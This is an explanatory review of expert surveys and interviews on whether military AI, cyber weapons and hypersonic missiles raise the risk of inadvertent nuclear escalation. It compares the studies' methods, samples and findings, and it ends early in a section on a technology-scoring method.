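# Expert surveys on whether AI and other emerging technologies raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation

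## What inadvertent nuclear escalation is and how AI could affect it

Inadvertent nuclear escalation happens when a state takes a step in a crisis or a conventional war without foreseeing that it will cross a rival's threshold and push the conflict towards nuclear use. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper by Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025). Researchers have asked nuclear and security specialists whether AI and other emerging technologies, meaning military technologies that are not yet mature or widely used, make such escalation more likely.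 The list of technologies varies by survey, but it usually includes cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles (manoeuvrable missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) alongside AI.

No conventional war has yet escalated into a nuclear exchange, so researchers cannot calculate from past cases how much AI adds to the danger, and they survey experts instead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, says that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not exist because the integration of AI into nuclear forces is at too early a stage. Experts who answer these surveys are therefore judging the mechanisms by which AI could affect escalation, and published arguments differ on whether those mechanisms would raise or lower the risk.

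### The kinds of escalation

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) quotes a RAND Corporation definition of escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds exist in the participants' minds, so a state may know its own but has to guess its rival's.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a conventional war, and a missile from A destroys a radar station in B that both guides air defences and watches for nuclear attack. The escalation is deliberate if A knows the radar watches for nuclear attack and strikes it to frighten B into giving way. It is inadvertent if A means to hit the radar but believes it only guides air defences, and so does not foresee what its loss would mean to B. It is accidental if A aimed at a fuel depot and a guidance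 fault sent the missile into the radar. If the radar is instead intact but falsely shows incoming nuclear missiles, and B believes the warning and launches, the result is war by false alarm.

Some writers use "inadvertent nuclear war" for war by false alarm, which can be confusing because B's leader orders the launch on purpose, though on a mistaken belief. Usage also varies in smaller ways. Chernavskikh and Palayer count both unauthorised and mistaken acts as accidental escalation. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) call escalation accidental when a state commits the act unintentionally, and inadvertent when the state does not know that the act crosses a red line. Real crises may not fit any of these definitions. Johnson imagines a third party that breaks into a state's nuclear command network while posing as that state's rival. Believing that the rival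 is preparing a first strike, the state deliberately responds to an intrusion the rival did not carry out.

Specialists call the network in that example NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. It consists of the people, sensors and links used to warn, order and restrain nuclear forces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) explains that, by some estimates, the American version has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they give the president early warning, a way to authenticate orders and secure two-way communication.

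Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. It depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. A leader who doubts that these forces would survive may decide to fire them early, which is deliberate rather than inadvertent escalation. A specialist can therefore think that AI damages crisis stability without thinking that it makes inadvertent escalation much more likely, and a survey that covers only one of the two will miss this distinction.

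### How AI could raise or lower the risk

States can use AI in NC3, on the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and in conventional forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer concentrate on conventional forces because states can use AI there to change the conditions of a nuclear decision without altering any nuclear system.

Militaries want AI partly to act faster than an opponent can respond. If both sides fight at that pace, a government may fear losing a conventional war before it has had time to consider its nuclear options. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how that government might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands, or give commanders advance authority to launch. Either choice leaves less time to notice a mistake, and people under time pressure rely more on intuition than on deliberate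 reasoning. How much this matters varies by country. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, as Chernavskikh and Palayer point out.

The same article in the *Texas National Security Review* also gives the opposing argument, that recognising a launch faster gives a leader more time to decide. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and software cuts the time needed to recognise it from five minutes to one, the leader gains four minutes. Horowitz and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, and the US Air Force and Space Force officers described in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* expect AI to speed up decision cycles and help orders get through. These claims are compatible with the worry about speed, because they concern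 the minutes between launch and impact, while the worry concerns the pace of the wider war. The effect depends largely on whether a military uses the saved minutes to check the warning or to strike sooner.

False information is a separate danger that leads most directly to war by false alarm. An algorithm that detects missile launches has to learn from examples, but no large collection of real nuclear attacks exists. Developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, so any error in the simulation could carry over into the warning system. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, describes the worst case as an AI system that warns leaders of an attack that is not happening. An adversary could also cause such a false warning by feeding false signals to the sensors or tampering with the training data.

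Writers on this subject nearly always cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that an early-warning system's report of incoming American missiles was false. The case is weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests, because the Soviet system used no machine learning. It shows that computers can raise false alarms and that a person can catch one, but not whether a modern system would raise more or fewer.

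Those who expect AI to reduce errors point to human failings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might reduce reliance on them. It also says that militaries test their weapons strictly because they want them to work, and that doubts about how to validate AI are already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. This is a reasonable account of how cautious organisations behave, but there are no real nuclear attacks on which to test a warning system, just as there are none on which to train it. The article also acknowledges that the elaborate safeguards around nuclear weapons can fail and may even make accidents more likely.

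Keeping a person in charge helps less if that person stops checking the machine's output. Psychologists call the tendency to accept that output over one's own judgement automation bias. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who monitored a task without automated help did better than people who had a very reliable but imperfect aid. The aided group missed events that the aid failed to flag. They also followed its advice when it contradicted their training and other, entirely valid indicators. American Patriot air-defence crews fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 after trusting their system's identification of the targets. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that AI spread across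 NC3 and beyond may give leaders false confidence in the information that reaches them.

Over-trust in AI may be temporary. The article in the *Texas National Security Review* proposes that users overestimate a new technology at first, then trust it less than it deserves (often after accidents), and finally come to a realistic view of it. In the second phase, an operator who distrusts a good warning system may ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Training should shorten the period of over-trust, because the people most prone to it have a little knowledge of AI and not much experience. If this model is right, an expert could say without contradiction that AI raises the risk over the next five years and lowers it over the five after that. The model is conceptual, though, and no data yet show which phase nuclear forces are in.

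AI may also threaten the forces a state would use to retaliate. Mobile missile launchers and submarines survive because they are hard to find. Drones could watch the launchers continuously while software combines the drones' images with other intelligence. Sensors in narrow seas, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. A state that believes its rival can find these forces has a reason to fire first in a crisis, or to build more weapons beforehand.

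Destroying a launcher is much harder than finding it, however. An attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, send the locations to its weapons and hit the targets before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. At sea, underwater drones have little power and poor communications, and the attacker would need an enormous number of sensors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes this case in detail, and adds that uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft or submarines with long endurance could make some small arsenals more secure, but with looser control. Chernavskikh and Palayer, who are more worried about AI overall, agree that large and varied arsenals will probably remain survivable in the near term, but think that smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

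That looks like substantial agreement on the engineering, but leaders' beliefs also matter. A leader who wrongly believes that the submarines are exposed faces the same temptation as one who is right. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that automation is more likely to be seen as improving attacks on nuclear forces than to actually improve them.

Conventional attacks on systems that also serve nuclear forces, such as the radar in the example above, are the path closest to inadvertent escalation in the strict sense. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. AI could make attacks on such systems more effective and therefore more tempting. Chernavskikh and Palayer imagine a country responding to an AI-assisted cyberattack on one of its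 dual-purpose satellites as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

Parts of this have already happened. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists attacks by uncrewed aircraft among the conditions for nuclear use. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, which suggests that its threshold was higher than the doctrine might have implied, though one war is weak evidence about a clash between two nuclear powers. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, writes in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India also used AI-enabled drones to attack nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, but he gives no details. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania,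 describes the same conflict only as Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistani territory.

By contrast, the commander of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that advanced AI improves deterrence, and pointed to its potential for integrating conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes those remarks and treats the integration as the problem, since an attack on a merged network could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a fast war would not take nuclear planners wholly by surprise, because they already expect conventional defeats and short deadlines. But it acknowledges that mixed command systems complicate this, and the optimists' reply is weaker on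 entanglement than on the other four mechanisms.

According to the two works that argue most strongly for AI's benefits, governments that trust their second-strike forces are likely to avoid dangerous automation, while governments that fear for those forces are likely to find it attractive. If so, AI's effect on the risk would differ considerably between countries such as the United States and North Korea, and respondents to a survey question about "AI" in general have to average over that difference.

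### AI in nuclear systems in 2026

Most public information concerns the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, simpler forms of AI are already used in areas of NC3 such as early-warning sensors, and may spread to decision support as confidence grows. In March 2026 the current head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning are now "integral" to the command's mission and help to interpret large streams of data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear applications are nonetheless "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Work on nuclear applications continues, for example in the cybersecurity of NC3. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*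 (2025) also identifies opportunities for more routine uses, in planning and predictive maintenance.

Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command. This claim is hard to check for China and Russia, and the officials Kimball quotes on the subject are all American. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would operate autonomously, but analysts disagree about how close it is to deployment.

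Governments have said more about what they will not do with AI. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements in favour of human control from China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none from Israel or North Korea. Some commitments are broader than others. In 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to *informing* and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Nearly all the problems described above, from false warnings to over-trusted advice, arise while someone is informing the decision, so a promise about the decision alone does not address most of them.

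None of these statements is binding. Perry World House wrote in 2026 that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. States also lack agreed definitions, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) lists "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control" among the terms that remain unclear. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments or have to use AI to keep up.

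The UN General Assembly demanded in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December, that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although some had already made much the same promise themselves.

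### Four ways of asking experts

Because there are good arguments on both sides and no data to decide between them, researchers rely on expert elicitation, meaning any structured way of collecting specialists' judgements. They have used four main forms.

In an opinion questionnaire, many specialists answer the same questions by choosing from fixed answers such as "increases the risk" or "no effect", and the result is the share who chose each answer. This share shows the direction of opinion and how widely respondents hold it, but not how large they think the effect is. If 85 out of 100 choose "increases the risk", one of them may have in mind a rise in the yearly probability of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and another a rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. Readers can easily mistake the 85 per cent for evidence of a large effect.

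In a technology-scoring exercise, experts score each technology on a list, perhaps from 1 to 5, for qualities such as its likely impact or how soon it will arrive. Researchers can then rank AI against hypersonic missiles or cyber weapons, which a general question about "emerging technologies" does not allow. The scores have an order but no fixed unit, so a score of 4 does not mean a technology is twice as dangerous as one with a score of 2. One expert's 4 may also be another's 3, and the top-ranked technology may still add very little risk if the others add none.

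Interviews are the best way to find out why someone holds a view. An interviewer can discover that a specialist who would have ticked "increases" is thinking only of states with small arsenals, or of war by false alarm rather than inadvertent escalation. But a researcher can usually interview only a few dozen people, asks each of them different follow-up questions, and then has to decide how to categorize their answers. If 7 out of 12 interviewees bring up automation bias, that shows some specialists are concerned about it, but it is a poor estimate of how many are, partly because the other five may not have thought to mention it.

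Only probability forecasts have respondents estimate the size of the risk directly. Each respondent gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a fixed date, such as 5 per cent by 2045. That probability covers every cause of the event, so a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of AI has to ask for a second one, such as the probability if nuclear-armed states kept AI out of their forces. A forecast also can't separate inadvertent war from deliberate war if the event's definition includes both. A 2024 forecasting survey, for example, asked about nuclear catastrophe, defined as a nuclear event that kills more than 10 million people.

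Forecasts of rare events are also very hard to check. A common method scores each forecast by the square of its error, so lower is better. If no catastrophe occurs by the deadline, a forecaster who said 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and one who said 5 per cent scores 0.0025. Both scores are excellent, although the second forecaster thought the danger five times as great, and a single uneventful period gives almost no help in choosing between them.

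## Surveys and interviews that ask experts whether the risk is rising

Four studies come close to asking specialists directly whether AI and other new military technologies make nuclear escalation more likely. Two are small research projects from 2020 and 2021. The third is a set of interviews that a non-profit published in 2025, and the fourth is a survey of American national security practitioners that closed in July 2026. Wherever the researchers counted answers, worried respondents outnumber unworried ones. But the groups are smaller than some descriptions suggest, and several questions concern related issues rather than inadvertent escalation itself.

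### The studies and their respondents

Onderco and Zutt's *Emerging technology and nuclear security* (2021) draws on a questionnaire answered by 85 experts and interviews with 14 decision-makers. The researchers asked about AI, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles, and most respondents came from Western countries. Both researchers worked at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and the Dutch foreign ministry funded the project.

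Earlier accounts of the same project report many more survey respondents. In September 2020 the two researchers wrote for the European Leadership Network (2020), a think tank on European security, that they had surveyed 400 security experts from around the world. A month later they presented their results at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The centre's summary of the event, *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, refers to a survey of 427 non-governmental experts and 14 members of European policy elites. The later journal article also reports 14 interviews, but four-fifths fewer survey respondents.

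Onderco and Zutt most likely invited 427 people and received 85 replies, a response rate of 20 per cent. This is an inference, because neither of the 2020 accounts makes clear whether the larger figure counts invitations or answers, but researchers very rarely discard four answers in five. The claim that "400 experts" judged hypersonic weapons the most disruptive technology is therefore probably based on 85 responses.

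In *Assessing Challenges and Opportunities in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Linda Jaeck, a research intern at the Peace Research Center Prague, adapted the same questionnaire to cover only AI and sought experts outside the West, whom the Rotterdam study had mostly missed. Of the 145 people Jaeck invited, eight completed the questionnaire and five gave interviews, three of them usable, for a total of 11 usable responses (8 per cent). Two came from Western experts, so nine people represented South Asia, China, Japan, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa. Jaeck lists this among the study's limitations and adds that some of the nine had studied or worked in the West.

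Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 people for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study conducted on behalf of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They describe them as leading experts on nuclear security and technological innovation but do not say how they chose them. They do name all 32, which is unusual and helpful. The interviewees include a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, the cryptographer Martin Hellman and the author Cory Doctorow. They also include one of NTI's co-chairs, its vice-chair, and an investor, Ray Rothrock, whom the researchers thank for helping to fund the study.

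The study therefore partly reflects what people around NTI already thought, though that doesn't make the interviewees wrong. The project grew out of conversations in NTI's own science and technology advisory group. Most of the 32 interviewees work in the United States. A few are European and one specializes in China, but none lists an affiliation in Russia, India or Pakistan.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest study, reports the views of 111 American practitioners who answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which also supported the work and is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Two of the four authors are from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict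 events.

Of these respondents, 93 per cent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, but their nuclear experience is less clear. Nearly half had served in the Pentagon and 36 per cent in the State Department, but only 13 per cent in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American warheads. The nuclear questions were part of a 70-question survey that also covered cyber security, intelligence and biological weapons. Some respondents evidently skipped questions, because the Institute for Security and Technology reports one headline result only for "those who answered both questions". Its summary does not give the number of people who answered the nuclear questions, so "half of respondents" could be a small number of people.

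The foreword is wrong to say that the sample size guarded against bias. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who warned about false confidence in AI, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write there that the sample size was "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction". If people who worry about AI are more willing to take part, a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of the same skewed group.

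### Answers on the direction of the risk

The table gives the result from each study that comes closest to the question of whether the risk is rising.

| Study | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onderco and Zutt | 85, mostly Western | Whether AI, cyber and hypersonic weapons are destabilising | The "vast majority" called all three destabilising |
| Jaeck | 11, nine of them non-Western | Effect of AI on inadvertent escalation | Four neutral; most of the others expected a rise |
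| Shaw and colleagues | 32, mostly American | Ways in which new technologies make nuclear use more or less likely | No counts |
| Institute for Security and Technology | American practitioners, from a sample of 111 | Putting AI into NC3 | 50% concerned, 21% positive |
| Institute for Security and Technology | American practitioners, from a sample of 111 | Effect of AI on the risk of US–China escalation | 54% expected a rise |

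The "vast majority" in the VCDNP summary refers to views on strategic and crisis stability in general, so it doesn't establish whether experts think the risk of inadvertent escalation is rising. Onderco and Zutt also asked about inadvertent escalation. According to Jaeck, who compared the two sets of answers, their experts were confident that emerging technologies would increase it.

The heading over Jaeck's own result, that the impact of AI on inadvertent escalation increases, is firmer than the experts' answers. Jaeck writes that experts "generally agreed" that the risk would probably rise if states used AI in nuclear weapon systems, but four of the 11 were neutral, so at most seven agreed. If those seven included both Western experts, only five of the nine non-Western experts agreed, which is weak support for a general statement about non-Western opinion.

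The four neutral respondents, however, said it was too early to know how well AI would work in nuclear systems or what safeguards would be possible, not that AI would have no effect. Jaeck mentions nobody who expected the risk to fall. A fairer heading would have been that somewhat more than half expected the risk to rise and the rest could not tell.

According to Jaeck, the question asked whether AI improves or worsens the risk of inadvertent escalation compared with smart conventional weapons, meaning precision-guided weapons without nuclear warheads. An expert who already considers those weapons very dangerous could therefore answer "neutral" and still be alarmed by AI.

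Jaeck found some regional variation. Experts from China and Latin America were seriously worried that AI would have unpredictable consequences, while most of those from Japan and from the Middle East and North Africa were less sceptical of it. But with nine people spread over five regions, a regional difference reflects the opinions of only one or two of them. Jaeck also asked whether AI could carry out strategic tasks, and about half of the respondents said it could. Onderco and Zutt's experts had been more doubtful about emerging technologies in general, and Jaeck interprets the difference as part of a wider trend in countries such as Japan and India towards delegating more to AI. Eleven answers are too few to support that conclusion, and Jaeck acknowledges that the matter needs more detailed research.

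The 2026 survey gives percentages, but for several different questions. Half of the respondents found the integration of AI into NC3 concerning, including 29 per cent who chose the strongest option, "very concerning", which the questionnaire defined as risks clearly outweighing benefits. About another 29 per cent fell somewhere in between, so more people picked the most negative answer than gave any positive one. These answers don't show whether respondents expect the danger to grow, because a respondent could think that AI in nuclear command would be a terrible mistake but that the United States is unlikely to make it.

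In the same survey, about 76 per cent of respondents expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and only 12 per cent expected no significant change. This result is easy to misread because "affect" covers both good and bad effects. In their written answers, respondents disagreed about whether AI would strengthen deterrence or reduce reliance on nuclear weapons, so the 76 per cent must include some who expected beneficial effects.

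The 54 per cent figure for US–China escalation is probably the best single indication collected since AI became widely used of whether experts think the risk is rising. It is a modest majority, especially for a group that mostly works on AI risk. The figure covers any escalation between the two countries, nuclear or not and deliberate or not, so the share who expect AI to raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation could be lower. It could also be higher, if some respondents thought AI would make deliberate escalation rarer and mistakes more common.

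The institute asked respondents for one probability, the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Forty per cent put it at 5 per cent or higher. The definition includes an AI-triggered nuclear war but also an engineered pandemic, so the figure does not measure the nuclear risk alone.

The NTI interviews were not designed to find out which way opinion leans. The interviewers asked each person six questions. The first was about risks that make nuclear use more likely, the second about opportunities to prevent it, and the third about how new technologies might make it more or less likely. The others concerned policy, neglected topics and investment. Shaw and colleagues report three categories of risk and three of opportunity, but much of that balance comes from the questions, because the interviewers never asked people to weigh the risks against the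 opportunities.

Shaw and colleagues present their report as a range of responses rather than a consensus, and say it doesn't speak for any one of the people they interviewed. They attribute points to "numerous interviewees", "several" or "one", without counts. The conclusion that the United States should stress innovation over replacing its Cold War arsenal is their own, and it would be wrong to cite the study as evidence that all 32 experts gave any particular warning.

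### AI compared with cyber and hypersonic weapons

Onderco and Zutt's respondents ranked hypersonic weapons as the most disruptive of the three technologies in the nuclear field, followed by cyber weapons and then AI. Jaeck reports that they also thought AI had the least effect of the three on inadvertent escalation. By contrast, discussions of the subject now tend to start with AI.

The experts' reasons, reported in the European Leadership Network article, show that the overall ranking mixes different dangers. Their main worry about hypersonic missiles was that a government under attack would have very little time to receive a warning, interpret it and respond. The same missile can also carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the target might assume it is nuclear. Onderco and Zutt conclude that states might adopt dangerous nuclear postures or attack first, though attacking first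 would be deliberate rather than inadvertent escalation.

The experts who ranked cyber weapons first described a risk closer to inadvertent escalation in the strict sense. They pointed to early-warning systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state might interfere with such a system as part of a conventional war and unintentionally start a nuclear crisis. One could therefore argue that cyber weapons should rank first for inadvertent escalation alone.

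Jaeck's respondents seem to contradict the ranking. Most were confident that AI matters more than other emerging technologies for both deterrence and disarmament. The difference may arise partly because Jaeck chose people whose research touched on both nuclear weapons and AI, and specialists tend to think their own subject is important. Jaeck's question was also broader. Many experts expect AI to help with disarmament, so a large impact need not be harmful.

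Again, the heading is stronger than the text supports. Some of the same respondents said that AI could undermine deterrence in some circumstances and make it more credible in others, and Jaeck concludes that nobody can yet compare AI's net impact with that of other technologies. Several respondents thought the comparison itself was misleading, because AI works in combination with cyber and space systems. An AI program that finds weaknesses in a rival's command network could count as either AI or cyber, and a respondent who counts it as cyber will make AI look safer.

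The age of the ranking is a bigger problem. Onderco and Zutt collected their answers by September 2020, less than a year after Russia announced deploying its Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle and more than two years before ChatGPT became popular. At the time, hypersonic weapons were in the news, and AI in nuclear systems was mostly a theoretical topic. The 2026 survey covered only AI, so it can't show whether experts would now rank the three differently.

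### Routes to nuclear use

Asked to pick the main risks of AI in NC3, 62 per cent of respondents to the 2026 survey named erroneous or ambiguous warnings, the same share named automation bias under time pressure, and 52 per cent named limited transparency. In their written answers, most described the central danger as inadvertent nuclear use or escalation through error, misinterpretation or faulty early warning, rather than a deliberate attack.

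Much of that is war started by a false alarm. The 2026 respondents and Jaeck's may therefore mean different things by "inadvertent" escalation, though both groups say it is a serious risk. Installing a bad warning system and bombing the wrong radar are errors that would need quite different remedies.

Several of NTI's interviewees thought an enemy could deliberately cause such mistakes by attacking the information that reaches the American president. For example, it could make deepfakes of trusted advisers, tamper with the data behind AI systems, launch cyberattacks on sensors, or blind selected sensors with strikes. Shaw and colleagues write that the enemy might want to provoke nuclear retaliation for an attack that never happened, make the president disbelieve a report of a real attack, or create doubt about whether American forces are ready and loyal.

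Those aims are not equally plausible. A rival has little reason to provoke a nuclear strike on itself, so the first makes sense mainly for a third party that wants two other states to fight. The second would suit a state that is actually attacking. Such false reassurance can be as dangerous as a false alarm, although it gets much less attention.

One interviewee worried about a more ordinary risk that could arise without any action by an enemy. Language models can instantly produce detailed, polished briefing papers. A president who reads one might assume that experienced staff had thought hard about its contents when nobody had. Few leaders have rehearsed a decision to use nuclear weapons, so most would have little experience to check the paper against.

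Jaeck's respondents gave similar reasons a few years earlier. An interviewee from China said that an adversary could feed an AI system misleading information, causing a country to misjudge its enemy's intentions and overreact. Another expert, drawing on the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that failures are inevitable in very complex systems whose parts interact, said that adding AI creates unanticipated ways to fail and gives hackers more to attack, even in systems not connected to the internet. The respondents who were clearest that the risk would rise worried most about a lack of human monitoring.

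Some Latin American respondents concluded from this that states should keep AI out of strategic tasks and confine it to tactical operations, where political leaders have more room to supervise it. SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer would probably disagree, because they think AI in conventional forces changes the conditions of a nuclear decision. Both positions count as "worried about AI" in a survey, even though they support opposite policies.

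The least familiar route to escalation in the NTI study is through the people who operate nuclear forces. Phones, apps and purchases leave a trail of data, or "digital exhaust" in the study's terms. In January 2023 a Ukrainian missile strike killed 89 Russian soldiers in occupied Donetsk, and Russia said their mobile phones had given away their location. NTI's interviewees imagined an enemy using such data to identify missile crews and then harass, deceive or distract them. One described a "digital decimation", planned over years, that would disable a tenth or more of a country's ability to retaliate. Doubts about its crews would give a government much the same reason to fire early as doubts about its missiles. This remains speculative, because the study's examples of real attacks come from conventional conflicts and election campaigns.

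NTI's interviewees also described how fast conventional weapons could blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. States have largely kept conventional warheads off their intercontinental missiles, so a warning of such a missile has been a fairly clear sign of nuclear attack. New ways to hit nuclear forces quickly with conventional weapons remove that clarity. This could lead to the kind of inadvertent escalation that Onderco and Zutt's cyber experts described. The interviews ended before Ukraine's drones struck Russian bomber bases in June 2025, and Shaw and colleagues later added the attack as an illustration.

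Armed forces also now rely on private satellite networks such as SpaceX's Starlink, and a collision with a commercial satellite, or debris from one, could damage a military satellite. Shaw and colleagues suggest that Russia, which one interviewee thought lacks the people to compete in emerging technologies over the long run, may plan to use nuclear weapons as a low-technology equaliser. Such use would be deliberate, so "new pathways to nuclear weapons use" covers more than inadvertent escalation. They do not report how many interviewees had deliberate use in mind and how many had inadvertent escalation in mind.

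The agreement between these accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were unconnected. Nuclear specialists read the same articles and go to the same conferences. The NTI list includes an adviser on AI and nuclear policy from the Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the 2026 survey. Because that survey was confidential, outsiders can't check how many people took part in both.

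### Benefits the same experts expect

Onderco and Zutt argue that emerging technologies increase nuclear risk but also create opportunities for disarmament. AI combined with remote sensing could make it easier to verify that states are keeping an agreement. They also think arms control would have to change. Inspectors can count hypersonic missiles much as they count other missiles, but they can't count cyber capabilities or algorithms that way, so Onderco and Zutt suggest agreements about behaviour instead, for example on how states may use AI in the nuclear field.

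Onderco and Zutt's experts doubted that new weapons would one day make nuclear ones unnecessary, partly because no other technology is as destructive. Ten of Jaeck's 11 respondents thought AI unlikely to replace nuclear weapons in strategic tasks, and one thought it somewhat likely. Shaw and colleagues are more optimistic and write that non-nuclear weapons could take over many missions that militaries have reserved for nuclear strikes. The two views are partly compatible, since a precise conventional missile might destroy a bunker that once required a nuclear warhead without frightening a rival government nearly as much.

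Most of Jaeck's respondents also doubted that better verification would lead to complete disarmament. They saw the obstacle as political and thought much of the technology already existed. One said the International Atomic Energy Agency was already using AI in a limited way to monitor Iran's compliance. Even so, most expected AI to influence disarmament eventually, by giving inspectors more data and making cheating harder.

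For escalation in a crisis, better warning is the more relevant benefit. NTI's interviewees frequently said that more sensors, and software that combines their data, could reduce false alarms and give leaders more confidence in true ones. In written answers to the 2026 survey, respondents likewise named monitoring, warning and situational awareness as AI's clearest contribution, though 62 per cent of respondents also saw a leading risk in these functions. The two views are compatible because a system that is right more often than its predecessor can still do more damage when it is wrong, if people have stopped checking it.

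Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", which would require combining several distinct AI models before a warning counted. If three models each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 cases and their errors are unrelated, all three will do so together once in a billion. But the errors may well be related, since all three models would have to be trained on simulated attacks, and a flaw in a shared simulation could cause errors in all of them. One interviewee urged great care with simulated data for that kind of task.

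One interviewee suggested that states could reassure rivals with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state could use one to show that a whole base or arsenal was operating within agreed limits, without disclosing where its weapons were. In a crisis, this could calm a government that feared an imminent attack, provided it trusted the sensors supplying the proof's data.

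The 2026 respondents agreed more about remedies than about whether the risk is rising. Seventy-two per cent supported confidence-building measures for AI, such as exchanges of information between rivals, 62 per cent supported red lines on specific uses, and 59 per cent supported using AI to verify treaties. In written answers, they almost unanimously insisted that AI must not dominate nuclear decisions, and many wanted states to test it slowly and begin with low-risk functions. They also agreed that there is not yet a robust way to verify how a state uses AI in its NC3. Without one, states would largely have to trust their rivals to observe any red lines there.

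## Studies in which experts score technologies one by one

Onderco and Zutt's respondents ranked AI as a single item, below hypersonic and cyber weapons. A specialist might fear a program that forges a general's voice but welcome one that sorts satellite images, and a single ranking cannot show that difference. In two later studies, experts scored several uses of AI separately on a series of questions. In both, AI for gathering intelligence scored as clearly less dangerous in a crisis than AI for cyber operations. The researchers then averaged the scores and sorted the technologies into groups, but the averages and groupings are weaker evidence than the scores themselves.

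### How the scoring method works

Both studies adapt STREAM (Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Methodology), which Popper, Kalra and colleagues originally designed at RAND to help American transport agencies choose new equipment. *Expediting Future Technologies for Enhancing Transportation System Performance* (2013), where they present the method, uses bridge deck inspection as its main example.

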